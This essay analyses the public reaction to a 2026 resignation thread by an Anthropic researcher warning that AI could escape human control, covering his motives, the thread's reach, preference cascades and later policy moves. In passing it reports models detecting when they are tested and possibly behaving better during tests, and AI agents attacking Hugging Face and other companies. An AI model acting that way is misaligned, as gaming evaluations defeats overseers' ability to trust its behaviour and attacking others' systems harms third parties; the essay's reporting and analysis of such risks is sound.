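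His forecast was bolder than Hubinger's. He told TIME that AI escaping human control was "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people acted, though according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he did not regard existing systems as an immediate threat to civilisation. He based his forecast on the speed of progress, especially in mathematics, and the attack on Hugging Face. Both were public, so an outsider could examine them as well as he could. He also mentioned one observation from his own work, that models detecting when they were being tested had become "just a daily fact". Researchers outside the companies can look for this too. It matters because a model that detects a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

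### What he gave up

Employees at Anthropic have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. The sacrifice is telling because he could have waited two more months, posted the same thread in November, and kept the first portion of his shares.

That portion might have been valuable. In September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly as early as mid-October and at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. The sale came on November 19, shortly after Coxon's first shares would have vested. But he did not publish the amount, so it is hard to judge how costly the signal was.

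He still owned shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own share sale at a reported valuation of more than $1 trillion. In theory he could profit if a frightening thread made AI look powerful or drove Anthropic's customers to OpenAI, its main rival. Neither motive fits what he wrote very well, since he was harsher about OpenAI's staff than about Anthropic's and suggested a ban that would have hurt both companies. He might also gain a career, since he told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's organisation, which writes forecasts about AI. A future salary from a small non-profit is a poor reason to leave Anthropic just before it sells its shares, though the admiration of people he respects could matter to him.

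Because Coxon used his name, anyone could examine all this, and people quickly did. Marcus describes an attempt at character assassination, apparently from the political right, that included a thread calling Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. Lambert (2026), who disagrees with Coxon about the risk of extinction, also dismissed these attacks in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* and pointed out that better-established researchers had vouched for his intentions. The attacks came from strangers, while Anthropic publicly responded with a routine statement about its strong safeguards, and its chief executive soon said that he mostly agreed with Coxon.

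### The missing documents

Reporters disagreed about whether Coxon was a whistleblower. Mills called him one in her headline. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said he was not one, because he had revealed no non-public information about the practices that worried him. Krietzberg is mostly right if the test is whether a speaker discloses something new. Coxon did disclose what colleagues and executives said in private, but he didn't name any decision, test or date.

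Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, makes the fullest version of this complaint. Coxon didn't identify a project that somebody could shut down, and he shared no e-mails or screenshots. Forlini's friend, an arts reporter, asked what she was supposed to do about the coming apocalypse, and Forlini found no answer in Coxon's thread. Her claim that he proposed no legislation is a little unfair, since he did mention a temporary ban, but he didn't say who should impose it, on which models, or for how long. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz feared that such general alarm would produce terrible policy.

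Coxon, a pretraining researcher, may have had no damning document to leak. If he had one, confidentiality agreements and the danger of helping attackers would have been reasons to keep it private. But he could have added detail without revealing secrets, such as how many people at Anthropic were working on controlling superintelligence, or which promise he expected the company to break first and how outsiders would notice. Outsiders could have checked that prediction within months.

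Forlini also sees an advantage in the vagueness. If Coxon had published a file of evidence, colleagues who shared his fears but had no file might have felt they had nothing to contribute. He asked them only to say what they believed. The next morning, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models. Both judgements are reasonable, and such a warning can justify an investigation but not yet a particular remedy.

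### Why so many people saw it

The thread's reach has more than one plausible explanation. paddo attributes it to the replies: earlier resignations had met silence from inside the company, but this time the head of alignment science agreed and gave a number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also says that Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". It suggests this is because researchers use a figure like 10% to mean that they are very uncertain, while other people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before take-off.

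The number was ordinary among researchers. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton had said 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The reply may have seemed like a confession because millions of people were hearing of these estimates for the first time.

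Lambert puts more weight on the public's state of mind. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September the ground had dried, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) give the order of events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The agents attacked other companies in July, OpenAI admitted part of this at the end of the month, and outsiders learned in August that the attacks had been much worse than the first announcements implied. They want AI development to stop, but the dates do not depend on their opinions.

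Lichtenberg adds that many Americans had turned against the industry for reasons unrelated to extinction. In three trackers, opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71% of respondents in two national polls opposed having one built near them, and 77% in another worried about higher electricity prices. When Hinton left Google in 2023, there was no comparable anger to support his warning.

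The launch was also well organised. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the first post within a quarter of an hour. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked safety groups to help spread the news, and calls the result "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a political campaign. Such preparation is normal for an announcement. It can explain a fast start, but nobody involved seems to have expected an audience of this size, and a press embargo does not reliably produce one.

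Comparing Coxon's thread with earlier warnings helps a little.

| Warning | Public support from current staff | After the Hugging Face attack? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Little | No | 6.1 million views |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Little | No | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Open letter, July 2026 | At least 1,100 signatures | Yes | Far less public attention than Coxon |
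| Coxon, September 2026 | Hubinger, Marks and Benton | Yes | 169 million views in five days |

The July letter is the most useful comparison. Employees of all the main Western AI companies, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support ways of deliberately slowing AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signers, Nolan more than 1,300, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter, about 1,337, perhaps because he counted later. The letter also came after the attack and had far more support from insiders than Coxon did, but it never became a topic among people who don't follow AI.

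Insider support and a recent incident were therefore not enough. The signers used careful institutional language and gave nothing up, whereas Coxon wrote "kill us all" and had just left his job. The comparison is imperfect because the worst facts about the attack came out only in August, after the letter. Some luck was probably involved too. Lichtenberg points out that something as dull as timing can make a post visible enough that the attention it gets attracts more.

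Several ordinary advantages could together explain why Coxon's audience was so much larger than Leike's. If a frightened public, quick confirmation and a well-prepared launch had each tripled the audience, together they would have multiplied it by 27, almost exactly the gap between the two. The tripling is an invented figure, used only for illustration.

### The preference cascade

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the reaction a preference cascade, according to paddo. In a preference cascade, people who have hidden an opinion begin to express it because they see others do so, and each new speaker makes it easier for the next. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled the underlying mechanism in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

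Suppose ten employees all privately think their company is reckless, and their thresholds for speaking out are 0 through 9. The employee with threshold 0 speaks whatever the others do. That is enough for the employee with threshold 1 to speak, two speakers are enough for the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

If the employee who needed one other speaker instead needs two, the employee with threshold 0 still speaks, but one speaker is too few for everyone else, so the other nine stay silent. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten hold the same opinion as before, but an outsider would now see a lone eccentric instead of unanimous alarm.

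In this model, very similar resignations can have very different results, and a quick reply from one colleague could matter a great deal. Hubinger's reply may have counted as more than one speaker because it showed junior employees that a senior colleague was willing to say this openly. Retaliation can also affect people who aren't punished themselves, since a company that slightly raises one person's threshold can silence nine people. OpenAI's exit agreements may have had this effect on people who agreed with Leike in 2024, and its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 probably made colleagues who agreed with Coxon more cautious.

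Whether the model fits this case is less certain, because it applies only if people had been hiding their opinions. Coxon told TIME that Anthropic's staff debated the risks openly and that OpenAI was more guarded, partly because it had more leaks. If hidden opinions drove the reaction, the biggest change should have come at OpenAI. Two of its safety employees did post, in a personal capacity, that the companies should slow down, but the replies that spread furthest came from Anthropic, where people already said such things to each other. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published a call for a slower pace two days before Coxon resigned.

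The main change at Anthropic may therefore have been the audience. Researchers repeated in public what they had long said at work, and the public noticed. The idea of a preference cascade seems to fit politicians better. A senator who privately worried about extinction in 2024 risked sounding like a crank if he said so, and that risk fell each time a colleague said it first. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the danger "scary as hell". But nobody measured his private opinion, or his threshold for speaking out, before September. Almost any sudden change can look like a preference cascade afterwards, and only an earlier confidential survey could show that people already held those opinions.

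Lichtenberg describes two less flattering kinds of cascade. In an information cascade, people stop relying on their own judgement and copy what others appear to believe. In an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Either kind can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

An employee who reveals an opinion she formed at work last year adds a little evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but someone who adopts that opinion because it is popular adds none. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, which helped spread the warning but gave no evidence either way about the danger. A listener should count only the people who had their own reasons for concern before September 8, and most of the 790,000 people who liked the post probably had none.

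### An appeal to colleagues

Coxon directed his main request to researchers at AI companies, who can act more directly than his other readers because no company can train a new model without them. But the colleagues he had talked to felt they could do very little. He described an atmosphere in which people had accepted the race as a fact and decided to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible.

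Staying may be a sensible decision for each researcher alone. A company can replace one researcher, and the one who leaves might have been more careful than his successor. A few hundred leaving at once, or refusing to begin a particular training run, would be much harder to replace. As with speaking out, whether each person acts depends on how many others do, but the threshold is much higher because a post on X takes an afternoon and resigning means giving up a salary. Stanciuc contrasts Coxon, who decided that the argument for staying was not good enough, with Hubinger, who agreed about the danger but decided that the argument was good enough. Agreement with a warning can easily spread among researchers without leading them to refuse the work.

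The 1,300 employees who had signed the July letter asking for a slower pace would have been an obvious group to organise. Coxon did not give them a shared demand with a date, such as refusing to start the next large training run until an outside evaluator had examined the last one. His minimum request was an agreement not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. No single employee could carry that out, because executives would have to negotiate it, but employees could have pressed for it together.

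### What had changed by December

Politicians across party lines reacted faster than they had to any earlier resignation. Besides Cruz, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders took up the warning and planned a briefing for other senators the following week. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

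Coxon had less influence on that week's legislation than the timing suggests. Within days of the thread, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but such a bill takes more than two days to draft, and paddo notes that Sanders was already working on it. The thread drew attention to the bill, which Congress had not passed by early December. The American government had also been preparing a voluntary system for reviewing new models since the summer, before Coxon spoke.

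Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board the day after Coxon resigned. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Despite the timing, his appointment was almost certainly not a response to Coxon, since a company does not choose a director overnight.

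Dario Amodei's reaction is the most likely effect of Coxon's warning on Anthropic. On September 12 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which opened with two of Coxon's concerns, recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face. He invited outside evaluators to watch what Anthropic was doing, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

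According to paddo, this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Amodei accepted the diagnosis but kept the decision about how fast to go for himself. The criticism is partly right. Coxon's central objection was that private companies should not make this decision, and a company that sets its own pace is still making it. But letting evaluators in is a real step if they can see internal models and publish their findings, because they could then check the claims that readers of the thread had to take on trust. Amodei could also agree about the danger and refuse to pause alone without contradicting himself, as could the executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

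It is unclear how much of the essay Coxon prompted. Its subjects had been under discussion since the July letter, which founders of Anthropic had signed, and Pachocki had published a similar argument on September 6. Both companies had already paused some evaluations or training after the summer's incidents. Amodei may have written most of the essay before Coxon resigned. But the thread did lead to Amodei's sentence on CNN, because nobody would otherwise have asked him whether he agreed with Coxon.

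The race continued despite Coxon's objection. OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28, and by the middle of November both companies had released new models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) listed them in *AI #195* on the day Anthropic went public, and noted that OpenAI now had "somewhat embedded evaluators", outsiders working partly within the company. This arrangement is close to what Amodei had offered, but it may have resulted more from the Hugging Face attack, which outsiders investigated at OpenAI's request in August, than from anyone's resignation.

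By December 3 Amodei had published a second essay on pacing. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he set out five things that legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The essay came three months after Coxon's thread, following incidents, elections and pressure from staff, so Coxon can claim at most a share of the credit. In November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had also signed a voluntary accord in Paris. It set no deadlines, and governments had been seeking such promises since 2023.

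Leike's resignation shows that a larger audience doesn't always bring larger results. Three months after Leike complained about his team's lack of computing power, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, TIME reported. This was weaker than the original promise of 20% for Leike's team alone, but employees could hold Altman to the number. Leike got this commitment with 6 million views and a specific complaint. The clearest thing Coxon won directly was a sentence on television, though he had 28 times the audience and a much larger subject.

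Coxon's effect on public opinion is harder to trace. CBS News and AP-NORC polled Americans about AI that autumn, and 64% said it was developing too fast. To attribute any of that concern to Coxon, a pollster would need answers to the same question from shortly before September 8. Answers to a different question wouldn't be comparable, because people who oppose a data centre near their home, for example, are responding to noise and electricity use as much as to AI. Even with identical wording, two polls of about 1,000 people can differ by four percentage points by chance, so a rise from 61% to 64% would not be evidence of a change.

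The midterm elections in November have the same problem on a larger scale. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but they talked mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters had been turning against data centres for half a year before anyone outside the industry had heard of Coxon.
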